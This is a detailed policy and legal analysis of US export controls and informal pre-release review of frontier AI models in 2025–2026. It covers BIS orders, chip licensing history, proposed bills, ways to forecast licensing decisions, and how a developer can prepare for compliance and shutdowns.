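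Critics with different politics agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes the executive order as an "involuntary" licensing system and says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". According to the paper, even the administration does not know what safety practices would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Before the Anthropic order, Heath (2026) had already objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the arrangement relied on executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

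The administration has repeatedly stressed that the framework is voluntary, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), and the text of the order supports this. Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It contains no penalty for staying out and gives officials nothing to approve, so a developer could ignore the framework without breaking any law.

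Conner calls the June 12 order a "stark contradiction" of that disclaimer. This goes too far legally, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 of the executive order authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's power to send letters. The charge is fairer as a description of policy, since a developer reading the executive order on June 2 would not have expected the government to stop a model by letter ten days later.

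The best test of whether a request is voluntary is what happens to someone who refuses it. The only reported refusal so far is Anthropic's, which did not pause its release when asked, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. This case is evidence for the critics, but Amazon's report on the safeguards complicates it. Nobody has yet declined a request about a model with no known problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If a developer misses that date, the government's reaction will be further evidence of whether such requests are voluntary.

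For the most capable closed models, "de facto licensing" seems a reasonable description of what happened in June and July. It fits open-weight models badly, since the framework leaves them out. The term also slightly overstates the protection companies get, because a company with a BIS license can ship lawfully until BIS revokes it, while completing a pre-release review gives a company no such protection. Fable 5 may be an example, if the government really had approved its deployment before the June order.

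| | Export license | Pre-release review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | ECRA and the EAR | Executive Order 14409, with no statute requiring developers to take part |
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State | The NSA decides which models are covered; nobody has a formal power to approve release |
| Deadline | 90 days to decide or refer to the President, with pauses | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners; no deadline for a result |
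| Reasons given | Written notice with the legal basis, and details where security allows | None required |
| Confidentiality | Published procedure, confidential applications | Unpublished framework; the order calls for protection of developers' secrets |
| Appeal | To the head of BIS, within 45 days of a final denial | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
| Effect of a favorable answer | The export is lawful, on the license's conditions | No legal protection |

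A developer that BIS refuses receives a document it can respond to. The pre-release review's one practical advantage is speed. OpenAI's 12-day delay was shorter than the time the reviewing departments alone can take over a license application. Some developers may prefer a quick, informal conversation to a slow procedure that gives them rights, though they would have no means of objecting if the conversation went badly.

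### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Some critics want Congress to replace the informal system with a formal one. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach failing, and that the United States needs the kind of licensing body the executive order was written to avoid. The argument is partly commercial, because each unpredictable pause in access to American models gives foreign customers a reason to switch to Chinese ones.

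By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Latest status | Who evaluates models | Condition for release |
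|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised version, with a summary published November 19 | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate December 3 | Independent organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards |

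Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bipartisan FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original bill relied heavily on disclosure, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents, and an independent auditor would check some of them every year. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. She is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill.

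This is the least prescriptive of the three. It would legally require much of the information the government now gets by asking, and it would let the government block a dangerous model. But it would not set a federal safety standard for developers to meet, so it might do little to address the complaint that nobody knows the requirements.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to making the present practice official. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalizing what the administration already does. Approval would have a legal basis and a regulator answerable for it, but developers would lose what freedom they now have, at least in theory, to refuse a request.

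Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Together, these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

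In its November announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised due process for developers, civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would be the closest statutory replacement for the June order. The commerce secretary would get it almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the secretary could halt a model without the standards meant to guide that decision.

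The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that currently has support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy. All three, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if they have not passed by early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats, which may help their chances.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three proposals deal with how companies develop and release models rather than with exports. Unless the final text also changed ECRA, a developer could win approval to release a model under the MONITOR Act and receive an is-informed letter about the same model the next day.

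## Predicting a licensing decision

A developer planning a launch or a foreign data center has to commit money before it knows what the government will do. It has to estimate whether the government will require a license, whether it will grant one, how long that will take, and whether the customer will still be able to buy when the license arrives. In the licensing of AI chips for China, the largest comparable record, the customer's ability to buy decided the outcome for months.

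### Five steps

A company can build an estimate in this order:

1. Read the stated review policy. A presumption of denial or approval tells the company where reviewers start, and any published conditions tell it what evidence to collect.
2. Look for past decisions on similar items, buyers and countries, and work out how often the government said yes.
3. Find out who will really decide, which may not be the office that receives the application.
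4. List the events that could change the answer, such as a newly discovered flaw in the model or a trade summit.
5. Give each question a range, such as 5 to 20 percent, and check whether the company's plan would change anywhere within it.

The first step is of little help for model weights, because no control list entry covers them and so they have no review policy of their own. If a letter under the military-intelligence rule required a license, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. Taken literally, that policy would have led Anthropic to expect refusals in June 2026, yet Lutnick cleared more than 100 organizations to use Mythos 5 within two weeks. He did it by writing another letter, so nobody learned how BIS would have handled an application.

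### The H20: a requirement, a reversal and a price

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with US restrictions on sales to China. On April 9, 2025, the government told the company that it needed a license anyway. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy, and it was unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2026* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company had expected a $5.5 billion charge and that it projected a further $8 billion in lost H20 revenue for the next quarter. Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because those sales would have had costs of their own.

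In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licenses after all. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of such chips to China. The published review policy mentioned no such payment, and ECRA forbids charging a fee for considering a license application.

Within about four months, the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, promised to approve licenses, and then approved them in exchange for payment. Someone who relied on the technical rules in March or the April decision to require a license would have wrongly predicted what the government did next, in April and July respectively.

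### The H200: permission without sales

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, and that the government would take 25 percent. The regulation followed five weeks later. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, in place of a presumption of denial. An applicant had to show three things:

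- The exports would not reduce the chip production capacity available to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer had compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.
- An independent tester in the United States had checked the chips' performance and security.

Anyone who read only the regulations that December would have found a presumption of denial that the President had already overruled.

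Sales followed slowly. By February 24, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In May, Reuters reported that the government had cleared about ten buyers but that none had received chips. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

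China was running its own licensing system. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first significant deliveries in August. Each buyer reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

A forecaster could have correctly predicted that Nvidia would get licenses to sell chips to China and still have been badly wrong about the revenue from them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

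### What the released license records show

License records are normally confidential, but ECRA lets certain congressional leaders see them and make them public. In December 2025, Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, used the statute to demand information about the H200 decision, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Gregory Meeks, 2025). Commerce later gave Congress a list of applications in confidence. The public saw no records until November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a set.

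From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) adds that 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to the Chinese military.

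The 26 percent figure counts chips rather than applications, and some of the remaining requests may have been pending or withdrawn, so it is a poor guide to the approval rate. BIS's overall denial rate of about 2 percent in 2023 is no better, since it includes routine shipments of all kinds of goods to friendly countries. The chance of approval for a given chip buyer could lie almost anywhere between the approval rates these two figures suggest.

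The records show more about the reviewers' priorities. In those six months, being on the Pentagon's list did not rule a buyer out, though an applicant might reasonably have assumed it would. Nearly a third of the approved chips were for four listed companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Commerce replied that its January rule imposed significant additional security requirements, and Nvidia said the approvals were subject to strict conditions.

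### Where chips and weights differ

If a company asks to export 200,000 chips, officials can compromise by allowing 50,000 and observing the results. Limiting the number of copies of a model would not work, because the recipient can make more from the first one. Officials have to vary something else, such as who receives the model, which version they get, or whether they get the weights or only remote access.

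Chip production is also limited, which explains the condition about supplies for American customers. That condition has no equivalent for weights. Remote access should also be easier to approve because the developer can end it the same day if officials change their minds, whereas a chip already in Shenzhen will keep working.

The buyers differ too. The released records cover only China, whereas an American model developer is more likely to need permission for a bank in Tokyo or for its own foreign engineers. The approval rate for Chinese chip buyers would be far too low an estimate for some of these cases. It might be too high for others, since a company like Tencent was able to get chips but might well not get the weights of a leading closed model.

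The chip record is a better guide to how the government makes decisions. The government told Nvidia in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 directly that they needed a license, without publishing a rule, and reversed each requirement within a few months. Senior political figures settled both outcomes in talks with the company. A developer should expect the same pattern, even if it can't use the percentages.

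### The people who decide

BIS and three other departments formally decide license applications, but more senior officials made the most important decisions in 2025 and 2026, and the people making them kept changing.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter published on June 18, six days after the order against Anthropic, described who was then running AI policy. David Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Lutnick, whom some had expected to leave, was back in favor because of the Anthropic letter. Treasury Secretary Bessent had no direct responsibility for testing AI, but he had received Amazon's complaint and was in a dispute with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over the government's response. A company that had spent a year learning what Sacks and Krishnan wanted would now have had to predict the decisions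 of other officials.

By November, decision-making had shifted again. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its own rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and this statement may be more useful to a forecaster than much of the rule because it identifies who directed it.

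Pressure can also come from inside BIS. Kessler, the head of the agency, pushed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If that is right, an application's chances depended partly on how much its product mattered to him.

### Events that change the answer

The order against Anthropic came after a partner reported a flaw, and officials had already worried for weeks about a customer's links to China. A developer can watch for both in its own business, but it has less control over diplomacy. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, Meeks complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", and pointed out that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to one of its restricted lists since October. If he is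 right, a licensing decision could depend as much on the date of a summit as on the merits of the application.

Scandals can also affect export policy. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster notes that people in the field had generally expected some of the rule's changes but not others. The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, and the public comment period began only then.

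The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers. A plan to run a model in one of these countries can therefore fail because of the hardware. For example, a Brazilian hospital group that wanted to run a developer's weights in São Paulo might now need a license for the new servers even if the weights need none.

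Votes in Congress predict licensing decisions less reliably than they seem to. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licenses for certain AI chips, although a prominent White House figure opposed it (Roll Call, 2026). BIS continued to approve H200 sales for months afterward.

### Why forecasts fail

Before June 2026, nobody appears to have published a dated forecast that the government would use an export order to stop a released model. The clearest evidence of what people expected is how surprised they were. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, describes an industry that had counted heavily on the administration leaving AI alone and now felt it was suffering a "regulatory rug-pull".

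The few earlier predictions about chips had mixed results. Nvidia overestimated its H20 charge by a billion dollars. In May 2025 an investor, Thomas Martin, told Fortune it was reasonable to ask whether the H20 had any market in China under this administration. Seven weeks later the government promised licenses, which seemed to show that it did. But H200 sales started slowly and ended early, partly because of China's own policy, and this suggests that his doubt was sound.

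Even good forecasters would struggle to predict licensing decisions about AI models. License files and is-informed letters are secret, so a company counting known cases will probably count too few. Only one order against a model is public, which isn't enough to calculate a reliable rate, and its circumstances were peculiar because Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department.

Developers also have no published measure of capability to test a model against. An official said Anthropic was singled out because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That reason depends on how a model compares with its rivals, so a developer's position can change when another developer releases a model. A forecast made when training starts may be out of date by the launch.

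Finally, the company's own behavior affects the result. Anthropic got its models back after sending staff to Washington and making commitments, and Nvidia got its promised licenses after lobbying and then agreed to share its revenue. An outsider predicting such a case has to guess what the company will offer as well as what the government will want. The company has an advantage because it knows what it is willing to offer.

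### From a range to a decision

A leading American developer could estimate its chance of receiving an order like Anthropic's in the coming year from past cases. Counting five leading developers over 2025 and 2026 gives one known order in ten developer-years, or 10 percent a year. If the developer counted every American company that trained a model, the rate would fall well below 1 percent. The rate would be much higher if it counted only models with exceptional hacking ability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed soon after, though by a request rather than an order. A range of 2 to 30 percent is wide, but a much narrower one would be hard to defend.

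A forecast with a wide range can still be useful for making a decision. Suppose the developer's model earns $20 million a day, $11 million of it from foreign users, and an order lasts 18 days, as the June order did. If the developer has to shut the model down for everyone, it loses 18 × $20 million = $360 million. If it can reliably cut off only foreign users, it loses 18 × $11 million = $198 million. Being able to separate users therefore saves the developer $162 million per order, which is the revenue from American users over those 18 days.

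| Chance of an order in a year | Expected loss with a full shutdown | Expected loss if only foreign users lose access | Value of separating users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7.2 million | $4.0 million | $3.2 million |
| 10% | $36.0 million | $19.8 million | $16.2 million |
| 30% | $108.0 million | $59.4 million | $48.6 million |

If a system for separating users costs $2 million a year, the developer should build it even if the chance of an order is at the bottom of the range, but at $60 million it should not build it even if the chance is at the top. At $20 million, the system pays for itself if the chance is above about 12 percent, so the developer only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

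The length of the order matters just as much. Lutnick set no end date in June, and the only order observed so far lasted 18 days. If the next one lasted 60 days, separating users would save $540 million, so the $20 million system would pay for itself even if the chance of an order were less than 4 percent. This calculation counts only revenue. The true loss would be smaller because a shutdown saves some computing costs, but larger if customers left for a competitor and didn't come back.

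The same approach works for a license application. If a developer thinks approval for its Brazilian customer would take four to nine months, and the customer can cancel after three, the developer can tell that it needs a different contract without estimating the chance of approval.

### Discretion or published criteria

Much of this uncertainty exists because the government decides case by case, and officials have serious reasons for doing so. They can act faster by letter than by formal rule. Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it, whereas BIS took eighteen months to formally remove a rule it had already stopped enforcing. If the government published a threshold for hacking ability, developers would know how to stay just below it and foreign intelligence services would learn what the United States can detect. Case-by-case decisions can also adapt to new technology. Kessler defended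 the H200 decision on the ground that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and the 2025 compute threshold shows how quickly a fixed number can stop reflecting the danger it was meant to measure.

The industry mainly complains that it doesn't know the procedure. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blamed officials for not hiring experts earlier. He also said it had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", though this was no longer true two weeks later. Some companies reportedly avoided asking the White House for clarification because they feared becoming subject to an export control themselves. OpenAI went along with the staged release of GPT-5.6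 but said that government vetting of early users should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE.

Unpredictable licensing also damages the government's own plans. In July 2025, Trump created a program to sell packages of American AI systems to allies, with faster license reviews for the companies chosen. Dean Ball told Axios that the government's readiness to end all foreign use of the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that decision-makers no longer cared about the program's strategy. A foreign ministry choosing a supplier has to do the same expected-cost calculation as the developer, with less information.

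A secret standard is also a poor way to make models safer, because a developer can't fix a problem before release without knowing what officials consider a problem. This seems the best argument for publishing criteria. The risk that developers will game a published threshold is only a partial objection, because a developer that weakens a model's hacking abilities to stay below the limit has done much of what the government wanted.

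Officials have good reason to keep the contents of the tests secret, but little reason to withhold almost anything else. They could keep the hacking test classified and still publish which kinds of ability concern them, who evaluates a model, how long that takes and what a developer must show to have an order lifted. The H200 rule did something similar for chips, in that it left the decision to officials but specified what applicants had to prove. The results were still not very predictable, and critics thought the approvals reckless, so publishing the conditions is only a partial remedy.

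The need for speed justifies an immediate order, but not one without an end date. BIS could let emergency orders on models lapse after 30 days unless it gave the developer written reasons for an extension. This limit would not have shortened the June order, but it would have given Anthropic's customers a date to plan around.

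## Running a multinational AI developer under possible controls

BIS has not promised to give warning before its next emergency order or to set an end date for it. A developer with staff, servers and customers in several countries has to prepare, and most of the preparation is record-keeping. In June 2026 Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so its American customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

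### Finding every copy of the weights

A single model exists in many copies. Engineers save versions during training, make compressed versions that are cheaper to run, keep backups, and send copies to testers and cloud companies. For each copy, the developer should record the country, the owner of the server, whether the file is encrypted, and who can open it. The record should include anyone with a decryption key, even if they have never used it, because BIS can treat sharing a key like sharing the file. It should also include the model's total training operations, in case a future control uses that measure again.

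A second list should cover people and programs that use the model without holding its weights. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns business customers that they may need controls on internal tools and autonomous agents that automatically send requests to a restricted model. Developers have the same problem internally. For example, a support tool in Dublin may call the newest model even though nobody decided to give that office access.

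Listing only the servers that customers use would save a developer time but miss forgotten copies of the weights, which are the most likely to cause a violation. The list isn't working if a routine scan finds a weights file that isn't on it, or if someone who changed teams six months ago can still open one.

### Choosing countries and cloud partners

Keeping all the weights in the United States is legally the simplest choice. The developer then exports no weights, and whether export controls cover its foreign sales depends only on whether remote access counts as an export, which is disputed. But distant users get slower answers, and some customers will not buy a service that processes their data abroad.

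Servers in other countries solve those problems but give little protection against a US order. Lutnick's letter covered reexports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports. On the government's reading of the law, Anthropic would still have needed a license to serve German customers from a copy of Fable 5 kept in Frankfurt. Foreign hosting makes sense for speed and for complying with data rules, but probably not for avoiding US controls.

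Exporting the hardware may need permission too, as exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore and three other countries now does. The abandoned 2025 rule would have gone further by limiting where companies could put their computing power if they used BIS's broadest data center authorization, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). An American company with 100,000 identical AI chips would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States. It could have put at most 25,000 outside the favored countries, including no more than 7,000 in any one country. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for this in the export regulations. A developer planning a large foreign site might still check its plans against these limits, since officials could revive them.

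Each cloud partner adds people who might access the weights and another system to switch off and on. After the June order, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers there got it back soon afterward. A hosting contract should name the permitted regions, say which of the host's staff can access the weights and set a time limit for stopping the model. If the host copies the weights to a new region without asking, in order to balance its load, the developer no longer controls where it exports them.

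### Security that a license might demand

The security conditions in the 2025 rule are still the best guide to what BIS might ask for, and published commitments cover some of them. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models. These include a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which closely resembles BIS's cap on outgoing data. But Anthropic designed these protections mainly against skilled criminals and other non-state groups. Its policy at the time did not cover defending against state programs that specifically targeted the company, and one of the grounds for the June order was a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

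RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels that can be used to compare such promises. The second should stop professional but opportunistic attackers, the fourth should stop most operations by leading state intelligence services, and the fifth should stop their highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended roughly the second level for a model that could significantly assist major cyberattacks. Both companies may since have done more than these documents required, but a license application that relied on the documents would not address state intelligence services, the threat that BIS reviewers would worry about most.

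Stronger protection slows research, because engineers wait for approvals and can't copy a model to wherever they want to test it. Temporary exemptions that nobody cancels are a common sign that staff find the rules too slow to follow.

### How a deemed export rule splits a team

Suppose that ten people in San Francisco train and repair a developer's newest model, and that the deemed export rule covers its weights. It is uncertain whether the rule does, because weights may count as object code. The table shows who would need a license to work on the model under three kinds of control.

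| Team members | Order like June's | Control on China and Russia only | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US citizens | No | No | No |
| Two permanent residents, born in China and Brazil | No | No | No |
| Two German citizens on work visas | Yes | No | No |
| Canadian citizen born in India, on a work visa | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Yes | No |
| **People needing a license** | **4** | **1** | **0** |

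The 2025 entry would have left the team intact because it exempted permanent employees. An order like June's would stop four people from working on the model the same day. They might also lose access to the newest model as a coding tool and have to use an older one. Anthropic wrote in its October 2026 stock market filing that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

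An employee becomes exempt from the rule when the government grants them permanent residence, but not while their application is pending. Refugees and people with asylum are also exempt. These exemptions apply only inside the United States. If a permanent resident opens the weights on a laptop in Toronto, the developer has made an ordinary export because the files have left the country.

Helping employees get permanent residence early is therefore good preparation, though it is often slow. US law limits how many employment-based green cards go each year to people born in any one country, and engineers born in India can wait more than ten years in the main categories. The Canadian on this team, who was born in India, would wait in the Indian queue. Any export license needed in the meantime would still be for Canada, because the deemed export rule does not depend on birthplace.

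Work visas don't change anyone's status under the export rules, and they have also become a financial risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, reports that the administration introduced a $100,000 fee in September 2025 for certain petitions under the H-1B program for skilled workers. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 and the government appealed. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would bring the total for some petitions to $203,265 if both took effect. A developer could avoid these fees by employing a researcher in London, but giving that researcher the weights would be an actual export.

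### How many researchers are foreign

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at leading laboratories access to their employers' best models. According to figures they cite, more than two-thirds of top-tier AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, and up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born.

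The first comes from MacroPolo, then a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It recorded where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had earned their undergraduate degrees. For the 2019 conference, 69 percent of the top-tier researchers working in the United States had earned theirs elsewhere. By the 2022 conference, the share had fallen to 63 percent. The sample includes university researchers, and someone who came from Beijing and later became a US citizen counts as foreign. Graylin and Rosenwasser name no source for the 70 percent, and "up to" suggests that it is the highest figure for any laboratory.

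Neither figure measures how many people an order would exclude. If 70 percent of a laboratory's staff were foreign-born and half of those had citizenship or permanent residence, an order would affect 35 percent of the staff, which is well short of a majority but enough to badly disrupt the laboratory. A developer can replace this guess with a count of its own employees.

### Dividing the work lawfully

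The developer could apply for licenses for named employees, which might take months, or set up a separate system that only exempt staff can enter. A separate system needs its own support staff. Signs that it is failing include a night with no eligible engineer on call, or people inside it pasting results into a shared chat. The most useful step is to limit access to the weights to the very few people whose jobs require it, which also reduces the risk of theft.

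Choosing employees for controlled work by citizenship could be illegal. US immigration law generally bars employers from hiring or firing by citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, and export rules give no reason to exclude permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports. It is safer to collect export-control information separately from the form that proves a new employee may work, and to ask only people whose jobs involve controlled items.

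### Checking customers

A developer can check where customers are, what nationality they have or who owns their company.

| Test | What the developer collects | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly blocks | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, billing address, phone number | Foreigners in the US; people who disguise their connection | Few, under an order covering every destination | Low; companies collect most of this already |
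| Nationality | Passport or residence document, and a certificate from employers about their staff | Users of borrowed accounts; Americans using the model abroad | Permanent residents with only a foreign passport | High, under both privacy and discrimination law |
| Ownership | Company records up to the ultimate parent | Foreign staff of American companies | American staff of foreign-owned companies | Moderate; records are often incomplete |

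The entries for errors are based on an order like the one in June, which applied to every destination and every foreign person. On the government's reading, even an American's use of Fable 5 from a hotel in Tokyo probably counted as an export. To comply, a developer would have needed to test both the location and the nationality of users. Testing for ownership would hardly have helped, because an American company can have users abroad. Legion LegalTech, for example, is a California company with developers in Canada.

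Ownership matters more for a control directed at China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies were getting around its location rule through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve. The abandoned 2025 control's rule was broader in one way, because it depended on where the ultimate parent was headquartered.

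Assessing indirect ownership takes some judgment. Suppose a Beijing company owns 70 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Singapore firm. Multiplying the shares gives 42 percent, which is below the limit. But the Beijing company controls the holding company, which controls the Singapore firm, and the US Treasury's similar rule for sanctions would count the whole 60 percent. Anthropic's announcement does not give a method for counting indirect ownership, but it also covers ownership structures that put a company under such control, so the Singapore firm should expect a refusal.

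Even a careful system lets some people through. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic discloses in its filing that third parties have circumvented its controls, that its compliance measures have not always worked, and that it has voluntarily reported past violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so a developer that relies on imperfect checks while an order is in force takes a legal risk.

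Collecting every user's passport and cutting off non-citizens would both carry legal risks. EU privacy law lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and a possible future order is a weak reason to hold millions of passports. A US order also does not count as a "legal obligation" under that law, so the developer would need another legal ground. British equality law treats refusing a service because of nationality as race discrimination, and a foreign government's order is not an automatic defense. California bars businesses from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires them to distinguish by verified immigration status. A developer that cut off non-citizens before any order existed could not use that exception.

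It seems best to build the nationality check but leave it off until an order requires it. Users who want to keep their access during an order could volunteer their documents beforehand, and business customers could certify which of their staff qualify. The developer would then hold sensitive records only for people who have a reason to provide them. As the expected-cost example showed, a way to separate users can be worth building even if an order is unlikely. If too few users volunteer, the developer will probably still have to shut everybody out.

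### Writing contracts

Developers had already protected themselves before June. On May 11, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that let the company suspend service without liability to the customer if the law prohibited providing it. ConductAtlas also quotes other Anthropic terms that allow suspension "at any time without notice" if the company reasonably believes that a legal requirement makes it necessary.

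These clauses leave the customer with nearly all the risk, and a large customer may not accept them. It might ask for a refund for the lost days, a right to leave after a fixed period, or guaranteed access to an older model. Access to an older model is probably the easiest for a developer to grant, since Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. For a customer that will hold the weights, the contract should specify who applies for a license, what happens to payments already made if BIS refuses, and when either side may end the agreement. It should also prohibit the customer from passing the weights on.

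Developers should also check their confidentiality clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let a company disclose the other side's confidential information when the law or a court requires it, but the company must promptly notify the other side unless notice is forbidden. That wording fits a subpoena better than a voluntary pre-release review, because no law requires the developer to give officials a customer's name in such a review. A developer that expects to share its list of early users, as OpenAI did, should get their consent first.

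A US Justice Department rule in effect since April 2025 gives developers another reason to review contracts. Zhou reports that the rule restricts sharing certain data with partners, suppliers, employees and investors linked to China, and that Anthropic expects it may have to renegotiate some agreements. A developer renegotiating its contracts could add export terms at the same time.

### Planning a shutdown

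A sensible target for a shutdown drill would be 90 minutes, the time officials reportedly gave Anthropic by telephone in June. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of the letter that followed.

The shutdown plan should name who can authorize a shutdown at night and on weekends, with deputies. It should include one procedure for cutting off everyone and another for cutting off only the people a government order covers. The developer has to end existing connections as well as block new ones, and its cloud partners have to act at the same time. The developer should keep the weights so that it can restart the model, and the access logs so that it can show when access stopped.

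Staffing can upset this plan because an order like June's applies to employees and customers at the same time. The engineer who knows how to turn the model off may lose the right to use it partway through the shutdown, so the developer needs at least one shutdown team made up entirely of exempt staff. A drill fails if the model still responds to a test request from any region or internal tool after the deadline.

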